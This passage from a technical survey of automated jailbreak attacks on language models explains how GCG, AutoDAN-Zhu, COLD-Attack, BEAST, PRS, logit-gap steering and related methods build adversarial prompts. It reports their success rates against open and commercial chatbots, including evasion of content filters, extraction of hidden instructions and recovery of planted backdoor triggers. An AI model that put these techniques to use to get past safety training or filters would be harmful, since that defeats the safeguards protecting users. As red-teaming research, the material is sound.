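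Zhu and colleagues also varied the weight of GCG-reg's penalty on Vicuna, but no setting gave both a high success rate and low perplexity. Guo and colleagues ran both GCG-reg and AutoDAN-Zhu and found a smaller gap between them. On Guanaco, the two attacks had almost the same perplexity (51 for GCG-reg and 50 for AutoDAN-Zhu), although GPT-4 judged AutoDAN-Zhu successful more often (80% compared with 68%). A penalty on a fixed-length string can evidently produce fairly likely text when the model is easy to attack. On Llama-2, which is harder to attack, GCG-reg's perplexity was 1,142 and its success rate was only 28%.

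Both attacks use token gradients and a readability term. They differ in whether the term influences the shortlist and in the order in which they write the tokens. AutoDAN-Zhu changed both at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Transfer to other models

Zhu and colleagues then optimised suffixes only on Vicuna-7B and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service. Azure screens both the prompt and the response for harmful content, so an attack had to pass two filters as well as get the model to comply. AutoDAN-Zhu succeeded on 58.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 28.9% to GPT-4, compared with 12.8% and 0% for GCG and 9.4% and 5.0% for GCG-reg.

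Readable suffixes did not help AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts get past Azure's prompt filter, which let through 79.4% of them, compared with 90.0% of GCG's. AutoDAN-Zhu's advantage came from how the models responded to the prompts that got through.

These rates probably overstate the number of harmful answers. In a separate test, two of the researchers labelled 200 responses from each model by hand. They counted 10.5% of GPT-4's responses as successes, compared with 23.5% using the check for refusal phrases. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 56.8% and 73.0%. GCG was also at a disadvantage because it had only one source model. It transferred much better in the original experiments, which used several source models and several suffixes per request.

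Zhu and colleagues suggest that when suffixes are optimised on only a few requests, readable ones are more likely to work on new requests. Their results for suffixes optimised on a single request are mixed. On Vicuna, AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes worked on 77.6% of new requests and GCG's on 44.0%. But AutoDAN-Zhu did slightly worse than GCG-reg on Guanaco (69.3% to 70.4%) and worse than GCG on Pythia (82.0% to 88.7%).

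### Familiar strategies

Many of the suffixes resemble tricks that people had already found by hand, even though the search starts without any example of a jailbreak and its objective rewards only likely text and a reply that opens by agreeing. Zhu and colleagues sort these suffixes into two groups. Some move the request into an unusual setting, such as a fictional world, a foreign language or a piece of computer code, which the model's safety training may not have covered. Others add many detailed instructions about the format or sources of the answer, so that following the instructions competes with refusing.

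The search also found a familiar approach when the researchers changed its target to making Vicuna-7B reveal its hidden instructions. Some of the results were plain requests to repeat the earlier text. These prompts succeeded 95.6% of the time on instructions the search had not seen, compared with 2.0% for a simple request the researchers wrote.

The sorting is based on selected examples, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often each strategy appears. Guo and colleagues measured heavy overlap among the prompts, which Zhu and colleagues describe as diverse. On a scale where 1 means the prompts share nearly all their phrases, AutoDAN-Zhu scored 1.00 on all four models Guo and colleagues tested, while COLD-Attack scored between 0.29 and 0.48.

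Garbled prompts may also contain recognisable strategies. *ADAPT* found that GCG's prompts were easier to interpret when they activated the chosen feature more strongly (a correlation of 0.645), even though the search did not favour fluent text. Readability may therefore make some strategies easier to notice without creating them.

### Time and performance on better-defended models

AutoDAN-Zhu needs about four rounds to settle on each token, and each round takes longer as the suffix grows. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a round was faster than a GCG step while the suffix had fewer than 20 tokens, but took twice as long at 100 to 150 tokens. The suffixes usually reached their highest success rate within 50 tokens, so they estimate that the total time to that point is similar to GCG's. With many requests, GCG is faster because it can start with one request and add the rest gradually.

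Others measured longer times. On an older graphics processor, Guo and colleagues measured 355 minutes per request for AutoDAN-Zhu on Vicuna and 157 for GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), which introduced BEAST, reports that AutoDAN-Zhu takes more than an hour per prompt on Vicuna.

AutoDAN-Zhu was also much weaker on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With the weight that had worked on the other models, a suffix optimised on one request succeeded on 11.3% of new requests, as judged by GPT-4, and had a perplexity of 225. Increasing the weight on the attack objective raised the success rate to 35.0% and the perplexity to 769. In the same test, GCG reached 11.7% and GCG-reg 0%, so AutoDAN-Zhu had the highest success rate of the three, but only with the heavier weight, which made its suffixes much less readable.

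Yi and colleagues cite the 35% figure as evidence that readable gradient-based attacks are ineffective against well-aligned models. Guo and colleagues report a success rate of 68% on Llama-2, as judged by GPT-4, with a perplexity of 152. But plain GCG also reached 68% in their experiment, twice its rate on the training requests in Zhu and colleagues' test. Guo and colleagues' set-up therefore seems to have been easier for both attacks.

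Thompson and Sklar found low-perplexity prompts that worked against Llama-2 on 96% of requests. The prompts had an average perplexity of 33 but often repeated the same tokens. Repetition lowers perplexity because a model assigns a higher probability to a token that has just appeared several times. Their search also found nonsense to which Llama-2 assigned a high probability, including one prompt with a perplexity of 17.6. To get text that looked natural to people, they had to average the perplexity over several models and add a separate penalty for repetition.

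## Optimising a table of logits and decoding it into text

AutoDAN-Zhu keeps its suffix readable by choosing one token at a time. Other attacks store the whole prompt as numbers, adjust every position at once by small amounts, and then convert the numbers into tokens. That conversion can spoil the attack and the text. COLD-Attack, the best-known readable attack of this kind, uses a language model to guide the conversion.

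### A prompt as a table

The table has a row of logits for each position in the prompt, and softmax turns each row into weights for the tokens in the vocabulary. A language model normally looks up the embedding of the token at each position, but here it receives the weighted average of all the embeddings. If a row has logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "rain", "snow" and "fog", the input at that position is 66.5% "rain", 24.5% "snow" and 9% "fog".

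A small change to a logit shifts this average only slightly, so the gradient is accurate for small steps, unlike GCG's estimates for whole-token replacements.

However, no user can type a blend of "rain" and "snow", and a model may respond as the attacker wants to the blend but not to either word alone. The attacker can bring a row closer to a single token by dividing its logits by a number below 1, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight on "rain" rises from 66.5% to 86.7%, and at 0.1 it exceeds 99.99%. But small changes in the other logits then barely affect the loss, so the table becomes less smooth.

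### GBDA

In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), the table describes a probability distribution over texts. (Chuan Guo, the first author, is not the Xingang Guo who led the work on COLD-Attack.) The method, GBDA, looks for a table from which random samples are likely to fool a text classifier. A random draw has no slope, so GBDA replaces it during the search with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

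weight of token j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / T) / sum over all tokens v of exp((θᵥ + gᵥ) / T)

Here θ is the logit in the table, g is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and T is the temperature. If the noise for "rain", "snow" and "fog" is 0.1, 1.6 and 0.3, the sums θ + g are 2.1, 2.6 and 0.3, so "snow" gets the largest weight although "rain" has the highest logit. As T approaches zero, the largest weight approaches 1. Over many draws of the noise, each token gets the largest weight with the probability given by the softmax of the original logits.

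GBDA's objective also includes terms for fluency and similarity to the original text. After the search, GBDA samples up to 100 texts from the table and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong. On one set of news stories, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues also varied the weight of the fluency term while keeping every other setting fixed. One story reported that the European Commission would approve talks on Turkey's accession to the EU. With the fluency term, GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and one "Turkey" to "Barcelona", and the classifier classified the story as business. Without the term, the altered story contained "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". Because both versions came from the same gradient-based search, this is direct evidence that the fluency term accounts for the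 difference in readability. However, there are only a few such examples, and GBDA starts from a real article and leaves most of it unchanged, whereas a jailbreak suffix has no original text to start from.

GBDA also draws the token at each position independently. If one row is split evenly between "New" and "Los" and the next between "York" and "Angeles", half the samples will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". The sampling step cannot correct these mismatches, although the fluency term can discourage tables that produce them.

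The tokens GBDA samples can change when they are decoded into text and tokenized again. For example, it might sample "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely stopped the attack from working.

### PEZ

PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, stores a point in embedding space for each position instead of a row of logits. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each point, computes the gradient of the loss for those tokens, and applies that gradient to the points:

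new points = old points − step size × gradient of the loss at the nearest tokens

Earlier methods moved the points to the nearest tokens after every update, which could leave the points stuck. For example, if two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and each update moves a prompt that starts at 0 by 0.2 to the right, a method that snaps to the nearest token returns the prompt to 0 every time. PEZ keeps the unsnapped position between updates, so the prompt reaches 0.6 after three updates and its nearest token becomes the one at 1.

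Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find short prompts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. The prompts mixed real words with gibberish. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the real words included "milkyway" and "campfire". PEZ picks the nearest token at each position regardless of whether it fits the tokens beside it, so a prompt can contain relevant words without forming a sentence.

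They also searched for prompts that help GPT-2 classify film reviews, this time adding a fluency term. None of the methods they compared produced coherent English. The fluency term had a very small weight, so this doesn't show that a heavier one would also fail. Restricting the prompt to real tokens also reduced accuracy, from 93.4% for a prompt of unrestricted points to 88.1% for the best PEZ prompts.

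The nearest tokens may also reveal little about what a continuous prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that for any piece of text, even one describing a different task, some continuous prompt has that text as its nearest tokens and performs a given task almost as well as the best continuous prompt.

PEZ and GBDA both did badly as jailbreaks when Guo and colleagues compared them with COLD-Attack. As judged by GPT-4, PEZ succeeded on 6% of requests to Vicuna and GBDA on 8%, whereas the plain request succeeded on 30%. The test may understate what the methods can do. Guo and colleagues don't mention GBDA's fluency term in describing their set-up, and they describe PEZ as converting points to tokens only at the end, which leaves out its main idea.

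### COLD decoding

COLD-Attack adapts a method designed for ordinary writing tasks. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 to write a sentence connecting the beginning and end of a story. In one story, the narrator finds a great pair of red shoes but ends up with a white pair without heels. COLD supplied the line "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock."

A model that writes from left to right finds this hard because it chooses each word without taking the ending into account. COLD instead holds the sentence as a table of logits and scores the whole table with an energy function, where lower is better. The energy is a weighted sum of terms, one for each requirement:

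E = λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + λ₃E₃ + …

Human raters gave COLD 3.06 out of 5 for how well the new sentence fitted the ending, compared with 2.68 for text written without regard to the ending. COLD scored slightly lower on grammar, at 4.44 compared with 4.57.

Guo and colleagues saw that they could turn this into a jailbreak by adding the attack loss as another energy term.

### The energy terms in COLD-Attack

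COLD-Attack uses four kinds of energy:

- **Attack success** is the same attack loss that GCG uses.
- **Fluency** compares each row of the table with a language model's prediction for that position.
- **Similarity** is the negative cosine similarity between the average token embedding of the new prompt and that of the original request.
- **Keywords** measures the overlap between the prompt and a list of words or phrases, which the attack can encourage or discourage.

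The similarity term ignores word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average embedding. It can keep a rewording on topic but can't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

The fluency energy is

E_fluency = −Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v | text before position i) × log softmax(ỹᵢ)(v)

where ỹᵢ is the row of logits for position i and v runs over the vocabulary. This is the cross-entropy between the language model's prediction and the row. Suppose the text so far is "The rain", and the model gives "falls" a probability of 0.7, "stops" 0.2 and "sings" 0.1. A row with the same three weights has an energy of 0.80. Reversing them, so that "sings" gets 0.7, raises it to 1.97.

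A row with 98% of its weight on "falls" and 1% on each of the others has an energy of 1.40, which is worse than that of the row with more evenly spread weight. The fluency term therefore rewards a row for matching the model's uncertainty, while AutoDAN-Zhu's readability term rewards the choice of one likely token. A table with low fluency energy may still give weight to several tokens at each position, and the best tokens at neighbouring positions may not fit together.

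### The Langevin update

COLD-Attack improves the table by repeating one update:

ỹⁿ⁺¹ = ỹⁿ − η∇E(ỹⁿ) + εⁿ

The gradient ∇E gives the slope of the total energy with respect to each logit in the table, η is the step size, and εⁿ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution. If a logit is 1.0, its slope is 0.4, the step size is 0.5 and the noise is 0.1, the new logit is 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9. Each step updates every logit in the table this way at the same time.

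This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. With suitable noise and step sizes, it produces samples with probability proportional to e^(−E), so low-energy prompts are the most common, but separate runs give different ones. COLD-Attack starts with a lot of noise, which helps the table escape poor solutions, and reduces the noise as the search goes on.

Surveys classify COLD-Attack as logit-based, but it uses gradients throughout its search because each update needs the gradient of the attack loss. If using gradients made prompts garbled, COLD-Attack's prompts should be garbled too.

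### Decoding with a language model's help

The simplest way to turn the finished table into text is to take the token with the highest logit in each row. Guo and colleagues warn that this can give disfluent text even with the fluency energy, because the other terms compete with it. They borrow a more careful procedure from COLD, which works from left to right:

1. Give a language model the request and the part of the prompt chosen so far.
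2. List the k tokens that the model considers most likely to come next.
3. Choose the token on this list with the highest logit in the table.
4. Add it to the prompt and move on to the next position.

For example, the harmless request for a limerick about rain might be followed so far by "Please make it", with logits in the table of 9 for "turbine", 6 for "short" and 4 for "funny". Taking the highest logit would produce "Please make it turbine". If the language model's list contains "short" and "funny" but not "turbine", guided decoding picks "short". The search still affects the result, because the model alone might have picked "funny".

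The list also depends on the tokens already chosen. After "New", it would probably include "York" and leave out "Angeles". This avoids the mismatches that GBDA can produce by drawing each token independently.

Guo and colleagues say that without this decoding method the result "is typically not fluent", but they don't measure the difference. Qin and colleagues measured the effect of the list's length, k, in the story task. As k rose from 2 to 100, the average grammar score fell steadily from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5. The fit with the story's ending improved from 2.88 to 3.09 as k rose to 10, then stopped improving. A short list keeps the text grammatical but limits how well the search can meet the other objectives.

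COLD-Attack therefore promotes readability in two ways, through the fluency energy and the limit on candidate tokens during decoding. The limit seems to matter more because decoding always applies it, whereas the search can accept a higher fluency energy in exchange for a lower attack loss, and Guo and colleagues gave the attack loss a far larger weight. When they raised the weight on fluency in a test on Llama-2, the success rate fell.

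### Suffixes, paraphrases and insertions

COLD-Attack changes the whole table at once, so it isn't limited to adding text at the end. Guo and colleagues combined the energy terms in three ways:

| Setting | What the attack writes | What the fluency term covers | Additional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Text after the request | The request and the suffix | Keywords, to keep refusal phrases out of the suffix |
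| Paraphrase | A new version of the request | The new version | Similarity to the original; optionally, keywords that set an emotional tone |
| Insertion | Text between the request and a further instruction | The request, the inserted text and the instruction | Keywords, to keep refusal phrases out of the inserted text |

The energy includes the attack loss in every setting. The keyword term for refusals applies to the prompt, unlike DSN's penalty, which applies to the response.

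The further instruction in the insertion setting might ask for a certain format or the style of a social media post. The new text has to follow from the request and lead into this instruction, much like the missing sentence in the story task. A defender who deletes the end of the prompt would remove the instruction but might leave the attack in place.

### Success rates and running time in 2024

The main test used 50 harmful requests, chosen from a set of 520 to cover many topics with few duplicates, and four open chatbots with about 7 billion parameters each. These are the success rates for suffixes, as judged by GPT-4:

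| Model | Request alone | PEZ | GBDA | GCG | COLD-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 6% | 8% | 92% | 86% |
| Guanaco-7B | 26% | 22% | 12% | 84% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 6% | 18% | 42% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 8% | 8% | 68% | 66% |

COLD-Attack roughly matched GCG on three of the models. Its large lead on Mistral overstates its advantage, because GCG stopped optimising a suffix as soon as the response contained no known refusal phrase. GCG met this simpler criterion on every request to Mistral, so it did not go on to improve the suffixes that GPT-4 later judged to have failed. COLD-Attack also produced eight suffixes per request, from which GPT-4 picked the one that led to the most harmful response, while GCG produced only one.

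COLD-Attack's success rates were similar on all 520 requests, from 67% on Llama-2 to 93% on Vicuna. They fell to 52–62% on the 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Guanaco and Llama-2. Suffixes optimised on the four small models worked on 16–32% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 30–36% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 2% and 6% for requests without a suffix.

COLD-Attack took 15 to 28 minutes per request on an older graphics processor, while GCG took 157 to 235. COLD-Attack was about ten times faster on average, ranging from less than seven times faster on Guanaco to almost sixteen times faster on Llama-2. GCG needed fewer steps but was slower because it runs the model on hundreds of candidate suffixes at each step. PEZ and GBDA were faster still, at about 8 minutes, but they rarely worked.

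The suffixes were mostly ordinary English that followed from the request. A BERT model trained to recognise consecutive sentences classified between 88% and 98% of them as plausible continuations. But their length was fixed, and several of the published examples break off mid-sentence.

The attack's paraphrases succeeded on 74–90% of requests. When GPT-4 reworded the requests, the rates were 4–24%, so rewording alone does not explain the result. Prompts with positive words worked better than those with negative words on Llama-2 (58% vs 40%) but worse on Mistral (60% vs 90%).

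In the insertion setting, Guo and colleagues compared COLD-Attack with AutoDAN-Zhu and GCG on Llama-2, using four kinds of further instruction. GPT-4 judged COLD-Attack successful on 80–88% of requests, AutoDAN-Zhu on 66–74% and GCG on 42–52%. The ranking depends on how success is judged, since a simple check for refusal phrases put AutoDAN-Zhu ahead for three of the four kinds.

### System prompts and the gap between table and text

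Guo and colleagues ran these tests without system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. After the paper was accepted, GitHub users who had reproduced the work raised this issue, and the researchers repeated the suffix test with system prompts. COLD-Attack's success rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 90% to 64% on Mistral and from 66% to 38% on Llama-2. On Vicuna, whose system prompt only describes a helpful and polite assistant, it was 88%, about the same as before.

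They suspect that the attack loss has to be very low to overcome a system prompt that stresses safety. GCG, which had only that loss to minimise, reached such values even with a system prompt. COLD-Attack, which also had to balance fluency and keywords, did not reach them even without one.

Converting the table to text adds to the difficulty because COLD-Attack measures its loss on the table, whereas GCG measures it on the tokens it will output. Guo and colleagues used a very low temperature to make each row almost a single token. A higher temperature would have let the search lower the table's loss further, but with less effect on the loss of the decoded text. Guided decoding can widen the gap between the two losses, since it may reject the token that made the table effective. Guo and colleagues suggest adding a GCG-like search to the decoding step so that it takes the loss on real tokens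 into account.

### Later relaxations

Several later attacks try to narrow this gap. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) stores weights instead of logits. An update can push a weight below 0 or above 1, so the attack moves each row to the nearest valid set of weights. For example, if an update moves a row from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.2 and −0.2, the nearest valid row is 1 and 0. This correction tends to set many weights to exactly 0, and a second correction limits how widely a row can spread its weight.

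*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) avoids the correction by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them. For example, if two weights are both 0.5 and an update doubles one and halves the other, they become 1.0 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) works on embeddings, as PEZ does, and adds a penalty that helps the search end at real tokens.

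Optimising the logits until each row settles on a real token does not guarantee readable text. For example, a row can put all its weight on "turbine" and still produce "Please make it turbine".

*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) instead changes how the numbers become text. It builds on attacks that search for prompts that make a model reason at great length or repeat itself. Those attacks adjust a short list of numbers, use a fixed random matrix to turn it into embeddings, and take the nearest tokens, as PEZ does. The 2026 method replaces the random matrix with a diffusion language model trained to produce natural text. The resulting prompts have much lower perplexity.

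## Searching with output probabilities and no gradients

AutoDAN-Zhu and COLD-Attack use gradients and still produce mostly readable prompts. A search without gradients tests the opposite case. If gradients cause garbled prompts, this search should produce readable ones even without a readability term in its objective.

Three attacks use no gradients: BEAST, PRS (a handwritten template combined with random search) and logit-gap steering. All three run the target model forwards and read its output probabilities. They get their candidate tokens from different places:

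| Attack | Source of candidate tokens | What the search measures |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | The target model's predictions for the next token | Probability of the whole target prefix |
| PRS | The whole vocabulary, at random | Probability of the first response token |
| Logit-gap steering | Tokens and phrases the target model finds likely | Refusal logit minus affirmative logit at the first response token |

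### BEAST

BEAST writes its suffix from left to right. It keeps a fixed number of partial suffixes, called a beam, and extends them one token at a time:

1. For each suffix in the beam, compute the target model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Sample several different tokens from these probabilities and add each one to a copy of the suffix.
3. Compute the attack loss of every extended suffix.
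4. Keep the suffixes with the lowest losses and return to step 1.

At the end, BEAST returns the suffix with the lowest loss it has found at any length.

The loss has no term for readability, but the sampling in step 2 favours readable prompts because it mostly proposes tokens that the model might have written anyway. Among the four candidates from the earlier example, a single draw would pick D 37% of the time, C 14% of the time, and B only about once in 160,000 draws. BEAST would therefore almost never evaluate B, even though B has the lowest loss. If a small sample contained C and D, BEAST would rank C first.

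The number of tokens sampled in step 2 sets the balance between readability and success. A larger sample is more likely to include a token that lowers the loss a lot. But BEAST never draws the same token twice for one suffix, so a larger sample also contains more unlikely tokens. After "by inject", where "ing" has a probability of 0.99, a sample of ten tokens must include at least nine that share the remaining 1%. Unlike AutoDAN-Zhu, BEAST then compares the ten by attack loss alone, so it can break the word for a tiny improvement. If BEAST sampled the whole vocabulary, it would no longer favour likely text.

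On Vicuna-7B, a narrow search succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds. A search with beam and sample sizes five times as large succeeded on 98% in 2.65 minutes, but its prompts were less readable.

Many of the published suffixes read like hurried instructions that drift off topic, with broken or misspelt words. For example, BEAST extended a harmless question about crime rates in an area with questions about house prices and "restauracles". *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* lists BEAST's prompts as readable in a comparison with other attacks, but calls the suffix "gibberish" in its form for human raters.

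The main test gave each attack one minute per request on a single graphics processor. It compared BEAST with AutoDAN-Zhu and two other attacks: PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and AutoDAN-Liu, a genetic search that starts from handwritten jailbreaks. These are the success rates on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | No attack | BEAST | PAIR | AutoDAN-Zhu | AutoDAN-Liu |
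|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 46% | 20% | 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 44% | 22% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 60% | 68% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The time limit accounts for much of BEAST's lead. Without it, AutoDAN-Liu reached a 100% success rate on Vicuna-7B in 2.87 minutes per request, slightly above BEAST's 98% in about the same time. PAIR reached only 56%, and AutoDAN-Zhu took 66 minutes to reach 70%.

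The judge's criterion was also lenient, since a prompt counted as a success if any of five responses to it contained no refusal phrases. In this case human raters largely agreed with the judge, rating 96% of 50 responses from Vicuna-7B as successful attacks.

BEAST did badly on Llama-2, where a second minute of searching raised its success rate only from 9% to 12%. The model's own predictions may rarely include the tokens that would overcome its safety training. GCG, which can use any token, succeeded far more often on Llama-2 in other studies, though it took much more time.

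BEAST can also build one suffix for several requests. It adds up the model's next-token logits across the requests and samples from the combined distribution, so the new token has to be fairly likely after each one. Suffixes built from ten requests succeeded on 84% of 80 new requests with Vicuna-7B and 68% with Vicuna-13B.

The same search can make models answer ordinary questions badly if it looks for a suffix that leads the model to write a response with high perplexity, as measured by the model's own probabilities. According to human raters, the share of wrong answers rose from 37% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 41% to 53% on Llama-2-7B. Llama-2's resistance to BEAST's jailbreaks did not extend to this attack.

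### PRS

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. The template surrounds the request with rules about how to respond. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at a time and keeps the changes that make the first token of the target prefix, such as "Sure", more likely.

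Zou and colleagues argued against targeting only the first token, since a model can say "Sure" and then change the subject. PRS addresses this problem with a template that prescribes how the response should open and continue, so the search only has to get the model to start.

PRS uses no gradients, but its suffixes are still garbled because, like GCG, it draws on the whole vocabulary and its objective has no readability term. In the earlier example, all four candidates lower the loss, so PRS would accept whichever it tried first.

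Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared pairs of neighbouring tokens in PRS prompts with pairs in a trillion tokens of real text. The prompts for Llama-2-7B relied heavily on pairs that never appear in the real text, while those for Llama-3.1-8B used more common pairs. How garbled the prompts are therefore depends partly on the target model.

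PRS is a strong counterexample to the idea that gradients cause garbling. It is also a very effective attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the response the highest possible score for harmfulness. The last column shows what happened when the search began with a suffix that had already worked on an easier request:

| Model | Template alone | Template and random search | Search from an earlier suffix |
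|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |

Without the search, the template never worked on Llama-3-8B but always worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where a suffix therefore could not have improved the result. A success rate for the whole prompt would not show this difference.

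The search's success also depends on the template. On GPT-4o, the standard template never worked, and random search barely helped. A template rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and the search then raised the rate to 100%. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the standard template succeeded on 8% of requests, or 12% with the search. A template containing an example of a harmful answer succeeded on 90% without the search.

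PRS needs the probability of only one token, so it can work through a commercial interface. OpenAI's interface showed the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and a suitable template was often enough to bring "Sure" into the top 20. GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities varied between identical queries, so random search sometimes kept a change that had only seemed to help, but it still worked most of the time.

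Anthropic's interface did not return output probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues found suffixes on GPT-4 and tried them on Claude models with the same template. The attack succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus.

Boreiko and colleagues later ran several attacks on ten open models, all with a system prompt that stressed safety. The average success rate was 89% for PRS, 28% for GCG and 10% for BEAST. Of these three, only PRS had a carefully written template, so we can't conclude from these results that random search is better than gradient-guided search.

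Random search can also work with a restricted set of candidate tokens. Andriushchenko and colleagues used it in a competition to find secret trigger phrases that the organisers had planted in five versions of Llama-2. Searching the whole vocabulary was too slow, so they kept only the tokens whose embeddings differed most between the versions. They reasoned that training on a trigger would shift the embeddings of its tokens. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, and the method won the competition. The restriction did not make the resulting prompts more readable, because it selected tokens without regard to whether they formed a sentence.

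### The gap between refusing and agreeing

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, start from a way to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing. They make one list of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and another of tokens that begin an agreement, such as "Sure". They then compare the two lists at the first position of the response:

gap = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any affirmative token

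Suppose a user asks the limerick-refusing model for a poem about rain. "Sorry" has the highest logit on its list, 9, and "Sure" has the highest on its list, 6. The gap is 3, so "Sorry" is about 20 times (e³) as likely as "Sure". A suffix that brings the gap below zero makes "Sure" more likely than "Sorry".

The gap resembles the hinge loss in GCG++, which compares a target token with its strongest competitor. But the gap covers only the first token, and any affirmative token on the list can serve as the target.

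Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful requests in three small models, before and after the developers trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The gap was wider after training on 97.5–99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. The median gap rose from −3.8 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 0.8 to 12.7 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 2.4 to 14.8 in gemma-2-2b.

The first token is a reasonable place to look for refusals in these models, because the trained models began their response with a token on the refusal list for 92–99% of the requests.

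The size of the gap depends on the word lists, so these numbers don't show that Llama is harder to attack than Qwen. In tests added for NeurIPS 2026, Li and Liu found that adding synonyms made no difference, but cutting each list to three tokens lowered Llama's average gap from 12.7 to −0.3. The measure works better for comparing prompts on one model than for ranking models.

### How logit-gap steering builds a suffix

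To find text that closes the gap, the attack takes tokens to which the model assigns fairly high probability after the request and estimates how much each would reduce the gap. It then combines the best ones until their estimated reductions add up to more than the initial gap. This sum is only a rough guide because each token changes the effect of the next.

One version of the search builds short sequences of tokens. Another collects whole phrases that the model tends to produce and keeps those that sound agreeable. Both versions join several pieces in different orders and keep the orders that score best. The attack then appends a one-word affirmative opening to the suffix.

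The phrase version mostly produces stock sentences in which an assistant offers to help, which are repetitive but easy to read. The token version often produces fragments and repeated words, although its candidates also come from the model's likely tokens. A token that is likely right after the request may not fit after another fragment, and joining the pieces by score does not smooth the transitions. Limiting the candidates therefore keeps the text readable only if the limit depends on the tokens just before each candidate.

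Li and Liu also tested whether the score was useful once they had restricted the candidates. It clearly helped in choosing the first token. The highest-scoring candidate reduced the gap by 2.1 to 4.8, depending on the model, while an average candidate widened it on two of the three models. The benefit was smaller for complete suffixes. Choosing tokens by score instead of at random raised the success rate from 40% to 50% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 38% to 40% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and made no clear difference on gemma-2b. With 50 requests per model, these differences are uncertain.

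### What the affirmative opening contributes

The main test used 520 harmful requests and 13 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Li and Liu searched for suffixes only on the smallest models and reused them on the larger ones. They counted a response as a success if a language model judged that it complied and stayed on topic.

They gave GCG's suffixes a two-word affirmative opening and ran several controls. The averages below give each of the 13 models equal weight:

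| Text added after the request | Average of 13 models | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random suffix | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 11% | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Two-word opening | 35% | 59% | 23% | 5% |
| Random suffix and two-word opening | 33% | 68% | 12% | 1% |
| GCG suffix and two-word opening | 35% | 66% | 25% | 3% |
| One-word opening | 26% | 23% | 11% | 4% |
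| Token-based suffix and one-word opening | 30% | 49% | 12% | 4% |
| Phrase-based suffix and one-word opening | 42% | 63% | 39% | 15% |

With the opening, a random suffix did almost as well as one from GCG. It did better on four of the 13 models and came within 2.5 percentage points on five more. The opening worked about as well with no suffix. Without the opening, GCG's suffixes succeeded more often than random ones (11% compared with 4%), but adding them to the opening barely raised the success rate on average.

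If a researcher reports only GCG's 35% success rate with the opening, readers may credit the suffix with successes that the opening would have achieved alone. Measuring the suffix's contribution requires testing the same prompt without the suffix and with a random one in its place. The same caution applies to PRS, because its template alone succeeded on anywhere from 0% to 100% of requests.

The control used universal suffixes that Li and Liu found on small models and transferred to others, so it does not show that GCG suffixes are useless in general. GCG is usually stronger when it optimises a suffix on the target model, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023 without adding an opening to the prompt.

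The same test applies to logit-gap steering. The one-word opening alone had an average success rate of 26%. Phrase-based suffixes raised this to 42%, but token-based ones added only four or five percentage points. Adding a suffix lowered the success rate on some models, including gemma-2b, where the phrase-based suffix reduced it from 20% to 15%.

### Eight suffixes instead of one

Li and Liu report much higher success rates when they try eight suffixes on each request and count a success if any of them works. These rates range from 38% on Qwen2.5-72B and gemma-3-27b to 95% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and average 77%.

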